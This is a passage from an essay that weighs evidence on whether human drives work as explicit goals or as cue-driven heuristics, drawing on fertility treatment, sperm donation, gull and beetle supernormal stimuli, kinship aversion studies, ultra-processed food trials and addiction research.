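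The clearest evidence that some people want children, and not just sex, comes from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A woman injects herself with hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, and a doctor collects them with a needle. Laboratory staff fertilise the eggs and grow the embryos for a few days, then the doctor places one in her womb. When this fails, many couples try again. Our ancestors did nothing like this, and it gives couples none of the pleasure of sex, but they do it because they have learned that it may produce a baby.

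IVF is the reverse of contraception, since it allows people to have a child without sex. The procedure is new to our species and usually to the person using it, and people try again after it fails. A set of heuristics could perhaps make people long for a child when they see other people's babies, but it is hard to see how it could lead them to seek IVF and keep trying unless it included the ability to plan for an outcome.

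Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, counts fertility treatment as a remarkable success for evolution. People could have stopped having babies after inventing birth control, but they go to great trouble to have them. Dynomight also suggests that culture may deserve much of the credit, because many people grow up with parents and neighbours who value children. Someone raised where babies seemed embarrassing would probably want them less. Even if a couple absorbed the wish for children from their culture, they can still pursue it as an explicit goal.

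There is strong evidence that people pursue having a family as an explicit goal, at least among those who plan their children. But some people don't want children, and others have them by accident and love them afterwards, as the standard argument says. Those who do want a family usually want only a limited number of children, and a couple who go through IVF for one child may use contraception for the next twenty years.

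### Children or genes?

In *A lot of people want kids* (If Anyone Builds It), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the suggestion that people who want children want roughly what selection favoured. They think that people care about children, love and family, and that hardly anyone cares about genes as such. They offer several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

Sperm and egg banks usually have to pay their donors, although in some countries donors give without payment. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete to donate and might even pay for the chance. Sperm donation is the better example, because egg donation requires injections and a minor operation, for which a donor might reasonably want compensation. Sperm banks turn away many applicants and limit how many families can use one donor. Even so, anyone who badly wanted more genetic offspring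 would see donating as a remarkable opportunity, and very few men apply.

Sperm donation is stronger evidence than falling birth rates about whether people want to spread their genes. A couple with that goal might still stop at two children because of the cost of a third, or because they believe that two well-supported children will have more descendants. Neither reason applies to a sperm donor, who does not pay to raise his genetic children. Donating is also cheap and easy to understand, so a man who planned to spread his genes should donate as soon as someone explained it to him. Most men have known about sperm donation for years and have not donated.

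One exception is a Dutch man, mentioned by Dynomight, who donated sperm so often that he may have 1,000 biological children. His case shows that a person can seek offspring on this scale, but we can't tell his motive from the number alone. He might have wanted to help childless couples, or enjoyed being in demand. If Anyone Builds It concedes that a handful of people may care deeply about propagating their genes, but adds that some of them probably want mainly to beat the competition. This is hard to test, because either motive would lead to much the same behaviour.

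Yudkowsky and Soares also say that most tyrants didn't try to have thousands of children, though some rulers came closer than this suggests. Kanazawa describes kings and emperors with very large harems, and credits Moulay Ismail, an emperor of Morocco, with at least 1,042 children. The exact total is unknown because the count left out later daughters and stopped including sons after it reached 700. That would be a strange way to count for someone trying to spread his genes, since a daughter inherits as many of them as a son. It makes more sense if the court cared about heirs and prestige. A large harem is also what one would expect from a powerful man who wanted a lot of sex.

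Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every illness, lives much longer and keeps the same personality. They expect that many parents would be thrilled, and that nearly everyone would eventually accept the treatment if it were cheap and proven. They think this shows that people love children and families but have no interest in propagating DNA.

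This is a prediction about what people would do, so it isn't evidence in the way the behaviour of actual donors is. People often misjudge what they would choose in situations they have never faced. The thought experiment is still useful because it separates children from genes, which normally go together, and lets readers ask themselves which they care about. Most would probably choose the healthy child. But a parent who cared a little about genes and much more about health would make the same choice. Acceptance would therefore show only that genes matter less to parents than a long and healthy life for their child, not that genes don't matter at all.

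What the new machinery does also matters. If it preserves the child's looks and talents and passes them on to the grandchildren, parents might accept it because the family resemblance survives. A treatment that made all later generations resemble strangers would be a harder test. Some parents who accepted the first treatment might refuse this one, and they would be right to say that they had never cared about the DNA itself.

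People's choices are mixed evidence on whether they want to pass on their genes. Adoptive parents raise children who carry none of their DNA, and many people have children with donated eggs or sperm. But many couples try repeatedly with their own eggs and sperm before they consider a donor. Parents who choose mitochondrial donation show the same preference. Doctors replace the mother's faulty mitochondria, and the 37 genes they contain, to spare her child a serious disease. A donor's egg would be a simpler way to avoid the disease, but these parents choose a treatment that replaces only those genes and keeps the rest of the mother's DNA.

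This suggests that many people do want a genetic connection with their children. They may want the child to resemble them, or think a genetic tie makes the child fully theirs. Some people also find adoption too difficult. None of these motives is a wish for as many copies of their genes as possible, which would also give them a reason to donate sperm or eggs. Gene propagation therefore seems to be a rare goal.

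### Could selection now favour a wish for children?

The economist Jason Collins commented on Caplan's post that people with baby fever will make up a larger part of the next generation. If the tendency is partly genetic, they should eventually dominate the population. Now that people can choose whether to have children, those who long for a baby can have many more than those who don't, so selection can favour that longing.

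Collins and Lionel Page later worked out the consequences in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2018). They started from studies of heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. In twin studies of Danish women, the estimated heritability of family size was near zero before birth rates fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. Estimates for modern populations mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and they used 0.3.

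Collins and Page's model depends on the fact that large families contribute more children to the next generation. If births fall at random among families, family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, and the average child grows up in a family with one more child than the average woman has. When women have two children on average, the average child comes from a family of three. With a heritability of 0.3, 30 percent of that difference passes to the next generation, so average fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation. They assume a generation lasts thirty years, so the rise is 0.05 children every five years.

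When Collins and Page added heritable fertility to the UN's method of projection, projected world fertility at the end of the century increased from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman, and projected population in 2100 increased from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. They say that cultural or environmental changes could make fertility rise faster or slower.

In an earlier paper, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) proposed that a recent rise in the birth rates of developed countries was the start of a lasting increase. Birth rates in most of these countries have since fallen. Selection may still be raising birth rates, but if so, something else has lowered them by more.

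In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022), Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues criticise the model for leaving out these other influences. The model implies that fertility always rises once a country has completed its transition to small families, but this did not happen in developed countries over the previous fifty years. In surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, the researchers found falling fertility in all but two. In India, fertility fell in each of 16 groups defined by region, religion, education and whether women lived in towns. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but both groups' family sizes fell by about 20 percent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

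They also show that a population can shrink even if one group keeps having large families. In their example, women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, and women in a low-fertility group have 0.33. Each daughter of a high-fertility mother has an 80 percent chance of staying in that group, so the daughters who stay replace only 96 percent of their mothers' generation (1.2 × 0.8). A quarter of the low-fertility group's daughters join the high-fertility group, but they are too few to make up the loss, and the whole population shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation.

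The example works best for traits that people learn, such as religious commitment. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed chances of switching don't match standard models of genetic inheritance. Their criticism is also about whether the population will grow, not whether selection favours a wish for children. Genes that favour that wish could become more common while housing costs or new social norms lead everyone to have fewer children. A co-author of the 2018 paper, replying on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, described heritability as a force against the decline and accepted that it may not bring fertility back above replacement.

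Nobody knows which traits selection is favouring. Collins and Page deliberately leave this open, mentioning the ability to attract a partner and physical fertility as well as the preference for children. They cite a study of a contemporary United States population that found heritabilities of 0.24 to 0.76 for desires, ideals and expectations about family size, so a stronger wish for a family is a plausible candidate. But they also mention conscientiousness, and careless people are more likely to forget a pill. If such lapses cause many of the extra births, selection could favour worse planning, and sexual desire would again lead to children more often. Selection could even favour a wish to spread one's genes, since a man with a heritable urge to donate sperm might pass it on to hundreds of children if sperm banks kept accepting him.

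## What do exaggerated and misleading cues show?

Couples who use contraception respond to ordinary sexual cues, but sex no longer leads to a child. Other inventions change the cue itself. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one it resembles. In the best-known cases, animals such as gulls and beetles prefer a crude dummy to the real thing. If human drives work in the same way, a good enough fake should motivate people at least as strongly as the original. Unlike gulls and beetles, people usually know that the fake is a fake, so their behaviour can show what happens when a drive and a belief conflict.

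### A striped rod and a beer bottle

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip, and the parent then brings up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed newly hatched chicks a series of cardboard heads to find out what made them peck. He believed that innate behaviour depends on only a few features of a situation. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) gives the male stickleback as one example. It attacks a crude model with a red belly but largely ignores a lifelike one without it.

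In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that the chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which hardly resembles a gull. They did not test this result statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-Backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it in a closely related species, using incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent. In one experiment, 31 chicks pecked the rod about 21.7 times in thirty seconds and a cardboard head 17.1 times. In another, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the head. In a third, the difference was not significant, perhaps because most of the other models shared several features with the rod and had made the chicks peck more at everything. The preference seems real, but its size varied a great deal between experiments.

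Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the cardboard head one at a time. White stripes raised the count by 6.7 pecks, a red bill by 3.5, extra length by 0.6 and thinness by 0.1. These add up to about 11, and the complete rod drew 10.5 more pecks than the plain head. The chicks apparently responded to each feature separately, and the responses added up, without the chicks checking whether the whole object looked like a parent. A bundle of heuristics should behave this way, although the effects did not add up as neatly when features were taken away from the rod one at a time.

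It isn't clear what the chicks were responding to. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick would see it from below, but a model of the underside did no better in Ross-Smith's tests than the ordinary side view. She suspects that the rod looks like food, since parents often bring up reddish, segmented worms. Chicks of another gull species peeped at model heads but were nearly silent while they pecked at rods, which fits this idea. If she is right, the chicks were trying to eat the rod rather than mistaking it for an exceptionally good parent.

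Tinbergen's more famous claim was that chicks prefer a red patch on the bill to a patch of any other colour. In his original data, however, the chicks had pecked more at a black patch. He blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. His later accounts described an experiment with equal showings that he never carried out. He left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and they eventually reached the biologist Carel ten Cate, as his doctoral student Machteld (2013) describes. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, carried out both versions of the experiment. Red again failed to come first when they showed it more often, because the chicks lost interest in it. It did come first when every model appeared equally often, so Tinbergen's guess about the chicks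 was right.

In the best-known insect example, male jewel beetles in Australia tried to mate with beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting from its small bumps attracted the males, because the female's pitted body reflects light in a similar way. They placed four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted bottles in total, and all stayed until the researchers removed them. According to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the bottles had long been dry, so the beetles were not after the beer, and one male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

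This is good evidence that a bottle can set off mating. It doesn't show that the bottle is a supernormal stimulus, because males would have to prefer it to a female, and the test didn't give them that choice. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, one of the researchers says that males make sperm with little effort, so an occasional mistake does them little harm. That seems doubtful for these males, since Rentz adds that ants were dragging beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

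Experience often corrects these errors. In Ross-Smith's tests of chicks that had spent time with their parents, the heavier and presumably older ones pecked less at flat models and more at solid heads. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish that grew up alone and courted a silvery ball, whereas males that grew up normally courted no model, however accurate. The innate cue in these animals is very broad, and learning narrows it. The behaviour of newly hatched chicks is therefore a poor guide to that of human adults, who have decades of experience with faces.

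### Why prefer something that never existed?

An innate response may keep increasing as the cue gets stronger. Suppose that for thousands of generations the redder of two objects was usually the better one to peck. Selection could then produce a chick that pecks harder the redder the object is. Nothing in the ancestral environment was redder than a healthy parent's bill or a fresh worm, so a preference for even redder objects did no harm and selection did not remove it. The preference would show only when someone presented the chick with an object painted a more extreme red.

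Such a response may not keep growing as the cue is exaggerated. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked most at rods between 3 and 4.5 millimetres thick, and less at thicker ones. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* describes a species with no clear preference for an unusually long, thin bill. Exaggeration can even weaken the response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports an experiment that played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows. The parents were expected to bring more food, but they did not, and the males brought less.

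Learning can also produce a preference for something more extreme than any natural example. This effect, *peak shift*, appears after an animal learns to respond to one stimulus and not to a similar one. Imagine a pigeon that gets grain for pecking a light with a brightness of 5, on some arbitrary scale, and nothing for pecking a light with a brightness of 4. Reward makes the bird more willing to peck at 5 and, to a lesser extent, at similar lights. We can draw this as a bell curve centred on 5. The lack of reward makes it less willing to peck at 4 and at similar lights, which we can draw as another bell curve, half as high and centred on 4. If both curves have a width (standard deviation) of 1, the strength of the response to a light of brightness *x* is

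response = e^(−(*x* − 5)²/2) − ½ e^(−(*x* − 4)²/2)

| Brightness | Effect of reward | Effect of no reward | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5.3 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The bird responds most strongly to a light near 5.3, although it has never had grain for pecking a light that bright. The effect of reward is almost as strong at 5.3 as at 5, because a bell curve is nearly flat at the top. The brighter light is also further from the one the bird has learned to avoid. The response weakens again for lights brighter than about 5.3.

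The model also predicts that the peak will not shift if the pigeon gets nothing at both 4 and 6, because the two losses balance and the strongest response remains at 5. *When time matters* cites a human experiment of this design that found no peak shift. Real animals' behaviour matches the model only roughly. The bumblebees in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* showed a weak shift, visiting a new colour beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded colour itself. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, adding the two curves explained only part of the ants' behaviour.

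Peak shift makes it harder to tell where a human preference came from. A taste for unusually large eyes could come from an innate response to a cue or from years of learning to tell one kind of face from another. The exaggerated face would be new to the species either way, but only an innate response would tell us much about the ancestral environment. People in these experiments can also use rules, and *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift appears when something makes it hard for them to do so. Someone who works out that "the brighter one wins" can apply the rule to a light far brighter than any in training, so a strong response to an extreme stimulus can also come from reasoning.

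### Faces and sexual imagery

The controlled evidence on supernormal stimuli is much narrower than popular accounts, which apply the idea to almost everything people enjoy too much, from engineered foods to pornography, soft toys and paintings. Some of the best evidence concerns infant faces. In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults*, Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs of babies to give them rounder faces, higher foreheads and larger eyes, or the reverse. Students found the more babyish faces cuter and reported a stronger wish to look after them.

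The altered faces still looked like normal babies, so this experiment shows that the response varies with the cue but doesn't show that people prefer a face more babyish than any real one. The large eyes of cartoon animals suggest that the response continues beyond the normal range, but cartoonists may have other reasons for drawing them, such as making an expression easy to read. Marco Costa and Leonardo Corazza found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips in painted portraits than in photographs. Ross-Smith cites their work as evidence that people prefer some exaggerated features, but it measures what artists paint, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

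Pictures arouse people sexually even though a photograph offers no chance of reproduction. To show that sexual imagery is supernormal, researchers would have to show that it provokes a stronger response than a real partner does. A fair comparison is difficult because a website also offers far more variety, without social risk or rejection. Someone who spends the evening there instead of going out might be responding to an exaggerated cue or just choosing the easier option.

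The viewer also knows that nobody is there. The beetle keeps trying to mate with the bottle even while ants eat him, but a man looking at a photograph doesn't try to mate with it. He becomes aroused, and may spend an hour searching for more pictures because he wants to be aroused. Reminding him that the woman is only an image wouldn't change his response. Similarly, someone can feel affection for a drawing of a puppy without putting down a bowl of water for it. In both cases the cue controls a feeling, while the person's beliefs still control most of what they do about it.

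### Strangers who feel like siblings

Cues of kinship allow a better comparison between a feeling and a belief, because people can say exactly how they are related. In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. Tooby and Cosmides based their version of this idea on evidence from Israeli kibbutzim, much of it from Joseph Shepher. In *Mate Selection among Second Generation Kibbutz Adolescents and Adults* (1971), Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same childhood group, and none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years.

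These numbers are striking but hard to interpret. Each childhood group contained only a few members of the opposite sex, and young people met many others in the army and at other kibbutzim, so few would have married within their group even if they had chosen partners at random. People may also not marry someone they find attractive, so marriage records measure desire only indirectly.

Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai therefore interviewed adults who had grown up in these groups about what they had felt (*Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, 2009). Many remembered being attracted to someone in the group, and hardly any described disgust. Shor and Simchai think the group's closeness and unspoken rules kept members from acting on their attraction, since a failed romance could have made life difficult for everyone.

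If they are right, people on the kibbutz were controlling a desire for the sake of an aim, which is nearly the opposite of what the kibbutz usually illustrates. But their interviews depend on memories of adolescence, and a weakened interest need not feel like disgust. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel replied in *Kinship on the Kibbutz* (2012) with a survey in which the longer people had lived with a groupmate, the more averse they felt to the idea of sex with that person. The kibbutz evidence probably supports weaker attraction among people who grew up together, but not the complete indifference that older accounts describe.

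Taiwan provides a harder test because families there tried to make the marriages happen. In a *minor marriage*, parents adopted a young girl, often a baby, and raised her with the son she would later marry. This was cheaper than paying for an adult bride. Everyone knew that the two were not siblings, and their families wanted them to have children. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf used household registers from the period of Japanese rule to compare these marriages with those of couples who first met at or near the time of their wedding. In *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association* (1995), he reports that the minor marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often.

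The effect was strongest when an adopted daughter had joined the household before she was about three, and much weaker when she had come later. Adopted daughters often came from poor families and had hard childhoods, which might explain some of the effect. But poverty and resentment don't easily explain why it depended on age, since a girl who was old enough to remember her own parents had at least as much to resent. Wolf's evidence is therefore stronger than Shepher's.

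Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, tried to identify the cues people use to recognise siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a brother or sister. A younger child can't have seen this with an older sibling, and has to rely on something else, such as how many years they have lived together. The researchers asked several hundred people about their siblings, including how often they did them favours, whether they would donate a kidney to them, and how disgusting they found the thought of sex with them.

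The answers matched the prediction. More years together went with greater generosity and stronger disgust among people who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a baby, but made little difference among those who had. Time together also seemed to matter among people with adopted or step-siblings, who knew they were not related by blood. These are correlations in self-reports, and families who live together for longer may differ in other ways. But a general fondness for one's family, or a rule learned from parents, does not easily explain why the years would matter only for people who lacked the better cue.

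### When a feeling ignores what a person knows

The Taiwanese couples knew the truth about their relationship, but knowing it did not make them desire each other. Most went through with the wedding, since refusing could mean a break with their parents, but over the following years they had fewer children than other couples. People can go through with a single event like a wedding despite their reluctance, but to have a large family they have to want sex, or at least put up with it, again and again for twenty years. A lack of desire can therefore affect many of these smaller decisions even when it doesn't prevent the marriage.

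This is evidence that the aversion works like a heuristic, because it responds to a childhood cue and information about ancestry doesn't switch it off. But the person who has the aversion isn't necessarily a bundle of heuristics, since they can take account of both the feeling and the facts. For example, a visitor on the glass floor of a tall tower can believe that the glass will hold her and still be frightened. Most visitors walk across carefully, holding the rail, so both the belief and the fear affect what they do.

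We can't tell from this behaviour how the two influences combine. The visitor's fear might directly affect her movements, against her plan. Or she might be planning throughout and taking her discomfort into account, as she would the price of the ticket. Similarly, a Taiwanese wife who avoided her husband could have been driven directly by aversion, or could have sensibly chosen to avoid something she found unpleasant. In both cases, the feeling doesn't depend on what the person knows, and the explanations differ only in how it affects her behaviour.

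People don't want to overcome every feeling that fails to match the facts of kinship. The cues that reduce sexual desire between children who grow up together also seem to make them generous to each other. A man who has lived with his adopted sister since she was a baby may offer her a kidney, although they are not genetically related. In evolutionary terms, this is as much a misfire as the beetle on the bottle. But he is not mistaken about anything. He knows she is adopted, and he would be baffled if someone expected him to withdraw the offer for that reason.

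## What do engineered foods and addictive drugs show?

Much of what a person knows also has no effect on their appetite. Reading the label on a packet of biscuits doesn't make them less tasty. Food is easier to study in experiments than kinship, because researchers can change what people eat, weigh what they leave, and repeat this for weeks. Drugs are a more extreme case, since they act directly on the brain and needn't look, smell or taste like anything our ancestors wanted.

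### What makes people eat more?

People can't directly sense how nourishing a meal is, so appetite relies on cues that used to go with nourishment. Taste is the quickest of these. Another is the bulk of food in the stomach, so people take in more energy before feeling full when their food is energy-dense. Fullness also takes time to build up, so people can eat more of a soft food that needs little chewing.

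Digestion provides a slower cue, because animals and people come to prefer flavours that they have eaten with calories. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews animal experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. Sugar and fat in the gut raise dopamine through separate pathways, and together they have a disproportionately large effect. Few natural foods contain a lot of both. Fruit has plenty of sugar but little fat, and nuts have the reverse, as PsyPost's *Scientists ultra processed foods are engineered to hijack your brain* points out. Breast milk is an exception, but only infants live on it. Ice cream and chocolate give adults the same combination.

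Nutrition researchers call a food *ultra-processed* if manufacturers make it mainly from industrial ingredients and additives. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when people eat mostly such foods. Ten men and ten women lived in a research hospital at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered about twice as much food as people needed, matched the two diets' meals for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked.

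People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Only about 0.7 kg of this 1.8 kg difference was fat. Much of the rest may have been water, since people ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so taste probably doesn't explain why they ate more on the ultra-processed one. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* proposes energy density and eating speed as explanations. Hall and colleagues had matched the density of the meals partly by dissolving fibre in drinks, which do little to make people feel full. Without the drinks, 300 grams of the ultra-processed meals contained about 590 calories, compared with about 320 for the unprocessed meals. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster,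 consuming an extra 17 calories a minute.

A later trial, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, separated the effect of eating speed from that of processing. Participants spent two weeks on each of two diets, both about 95 percent ultra-processed. One consisted of foods that people eat quickly and the other of foods that they eat slowly. This difference affected participants' energy intake over the whole two weeks.

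Protein may also matter. Hall's participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, although the ultra-processed food contained slightly less of it. If people keep eating until they have had enough protein, they will eat more of a food that has less of it. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the extra calories. It also doesn't explain why participants didn't choose the dishes with the most protein.

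These results fit well with the idea that a bundle of heuristics drives eating, but the trial gave explicit goals little chance to influence it. The researchers told participants that this was not a weight-loss study, dressed them in loose clothing and hid their weight from them, so someone who wanted to stay slim would have had trouble noticing any weight gain. The trial therefore shows how much people eat when they follow their appetites, but not whether they can control them.

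### Carrots and French toast

The psychologist Jeff Brunstrom and his colleagues think that people choose food more intelligently than this suggests. In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, they reanalysed Hall's data and found that people's unprocessed meals were 57 percent heavier than their ultra-processed ones but contained about 110 fewer calories each. According to Newsmax's *Eating Whole Foods Allows More Food, Less Calories* (2026), participants filled up on fruit and vegetables and took less of denser foods such as steak, pasta and cream. Eating only the dense foods would have left them short of several vitamins and minerals. Brunstrom suggests that people have a "nutritional intelligence" that helps them avoid such shortages.

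On the unprocessed diet, most people got their vitamin A from carrots. On the ultra-processed diet, the richest sources were French toast sticks and pancakes, partly because manufacturers add vitamins to such foods. If people have some way of seeking out vitamins, it used to lead them to vegetables and now also leads them to pancakes, which would make it a clear example of a proxy that now misleads. Such an ability would also mean that appetite can correct more kinds of shortage than a liking for sweetness, fat and salt could.

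The evidence for this ability is indirect, though. Brunstrom's team looked for the pattern after the trial was over, in only twenty people. Those people had heard all their lives that vegetables are good for them, so some may have chosen the carrots for that reason. A better test would change a food's vitamin content without changing its taste or telling the participants. Another reanalysis of the same meals, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, concludes that people are somewhat sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, so they may adjust for density, but not by enough.

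### Does the effect hold at home?

*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with 55 hospital staff in England, nearly all women. All were overweight and got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They followed an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each, with a four-week break between. Both diets met the British government's guidelines on healthy eating. The researchers delivered the food to participants' homes for free and let them eat as much as they wanted.

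People lost 2.06 percent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 percent on the ultra-processed one. Ultra-processed food therefore doesn't always make people gain weight, at least when it replaces a worse diet. The comparison is harder to interpret than Hall's because people lost less weight on whichever diet came second, and because the researchers relied on food diaries, which many participants didn't return.

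The minimally processed diet was harder to keep to than the ultra-processed diet, even though it did more to weaken people's cravings. Ten people withdrew while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. Participants rated the flavour of the minimally processed food lower and found it more trouble to prepare, but on that diet they also reported fewer cravings for savoury food and found it easier to resist the food they craved most.

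Other trials give mixed results. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* describes a Japanese trial in which men ate about 814 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet, but the trial had only nine participants. According to the same article, Hall's two menus differed in much more than processing. For example, one offered ravioli and the other baked cod. Hall's own data give some support to this criticism. On one day a week participants lived in a sealed chamber and ate a separate set of meals, and on those days they ate about the same amount on both diets. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* reports a trial of 43 young men, led by Preston, that found no significant difference in energy intake, although nobody objectively checked what the men ate at home.

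Two trials reported in the press in 2026 add a little evidence. One of the researchers describes the first in Down To Earth's *Eating less ultraprocessed food supports healthier ageing, new research shows*. Americans aged 65 and over ate fewer calories and lost weight on two diets low in ultra-processed food, without being told to do either. The trial compared these diets with their usual ones, which differed in many other ways. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match*, reports that a single ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than an unprocessed meal with nearly identical nutrients. That trial studied metabolism, so it doesn't show that people would go on to eat more.

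Overall, the evidence that soft, dense food leads people to overeat is fairly strong. The evidence that processing itself does so is weaker.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that the brain produces wanting and liking separately, so wanting something is more than expecting to enjoy it, even though people usually enjoy what they want. *Liking* is the pleasure of having something, and *wanting* is the pull towards it, which cues such as a smell or a familiar street corner can trigger.

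Their best evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved beside it. But they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Raising dopamine makes animals work harder for sweet food, but they show no more sign of pleasure when they get it.

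This could explain why some people crave drugs they no longer enjoy. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, whether or not they do the user any good. Berridge and Robinson think repeated use makes the system oversensitive in some people, so that the drug and its cues produce increasingly strong wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades. This oversensitivity can last for years after someone quits.

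The exaggerated cues that attract gulls and beetles work through the senses, but a drug can bypass the senses and act on the brain directly. For our ancestors, a rise in dopamine usually followed something worth returning to, such as ripe fruit, so the rise was itself a kind of proxy for finding such things. Someone who injects a drug can produce the same rise without having found any of them.

Wanting in this sense is close to what the heuristic model describes, because a cue sets it off and it can persist against the person's judgement. A smoker who has decided to stop, and expects little pleasure from the next cigarette, may still feel a strong pull when a friend lights one. But the pull isn't tied to a particular movement, since she can satisfy it by asking for a cigarette, walking to a shop or searching an old coat.

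### A day's work for half a day's smoking

The Efe of the Ituri Forest show how much planning a craving can involve. Tobacco and cannabis reached these hunter-gatherers only recently. The anthropologist Robert Bailey, whom Symons quotes, found in 1985 that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with terrible effects on their health. Bailey knew people who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours, and walked back the same day. The eleven-hour trip earned them enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours.

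The smoker's desire for tobacco is a misfire, since it brings no benefit that would have led natural selection to favour it. But the smoker plans the trip to get tobacco. Walking through the forest and working for a villager don't themselves satisfy the craving, and they make sense only because the smoker expects tobacco at the end.

By the test of changed consequences, the smoker's trip is explicit goal pursuit. If he heard that the village had run out of tobacco, he would presumably stay at home or try another village. A regular smoker may well do parts of the trip without much thought. But a chain of habits, in which the discomfort of running out sends him down a familiar path and the sight of the village sets him to work, would not explain why the news changed his plans.

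Heavy smokers planned how to satisfy their craving, and in doing so gave up chances to earn large amounts of food and many useful goods. Efe men who smoked tended to own less, and men who owned less were less likely to find wives. Poverty might have led some of them to smoke, so the correlation doesn't prove that smoking kept them single. Even so, their ability to plan didn't protect them from a harmful desire, and it probably helped them satisfy it more often.

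### Can food be addictive?

About 14 percent of adults report eating in ways that meet the criteria of the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire modelled on the diagnosis of drug addiction. *Now is the time to recognize and respond to addiction* says that this is similar to the rate of alcohol-use disorders, and that nearly 300 studies in 36 countries have documented such eating. According to *Low carbohydrate and psychoeducational programs show promise*, the foods that cause people the most trouble include pizza, chocolate, crisps, biscuits and ice cream. Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*, argue that manufacturers design such products to be eaten quickly and in excess.

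The two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5 and the ICD-10, don't list food addiction. Lustig (2025), in *The battle over “food addiction”*, defends the idea but sets out the usual objections. One is that everybody eats these foods and only some people seem to become addicted. Most people who drink alcohol don't become addicted to it either, so this isn't a strong objection. Another is that people who stop eating a food don't go through withdrawal as heroin users do, though supporters of the idea say that some do have withdrawal symptoms. Critics also suggest that people may be addicted to eating, and not to anything in the food.

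Part of the dispute is about dopamine. Supporters have often said that foods rich in sugar and fat raise it in much the same way as drugs. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2025), the published version of the study by Darcey and colleagues, tested this in 50 healthy young adults. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Any extra dopamine the brain releases displaces some of the tracer, which weakens the signal the scanner picks up. They scanned each person after a night without food and again starting thirty minutes after the person drank a vanilla milkshake.

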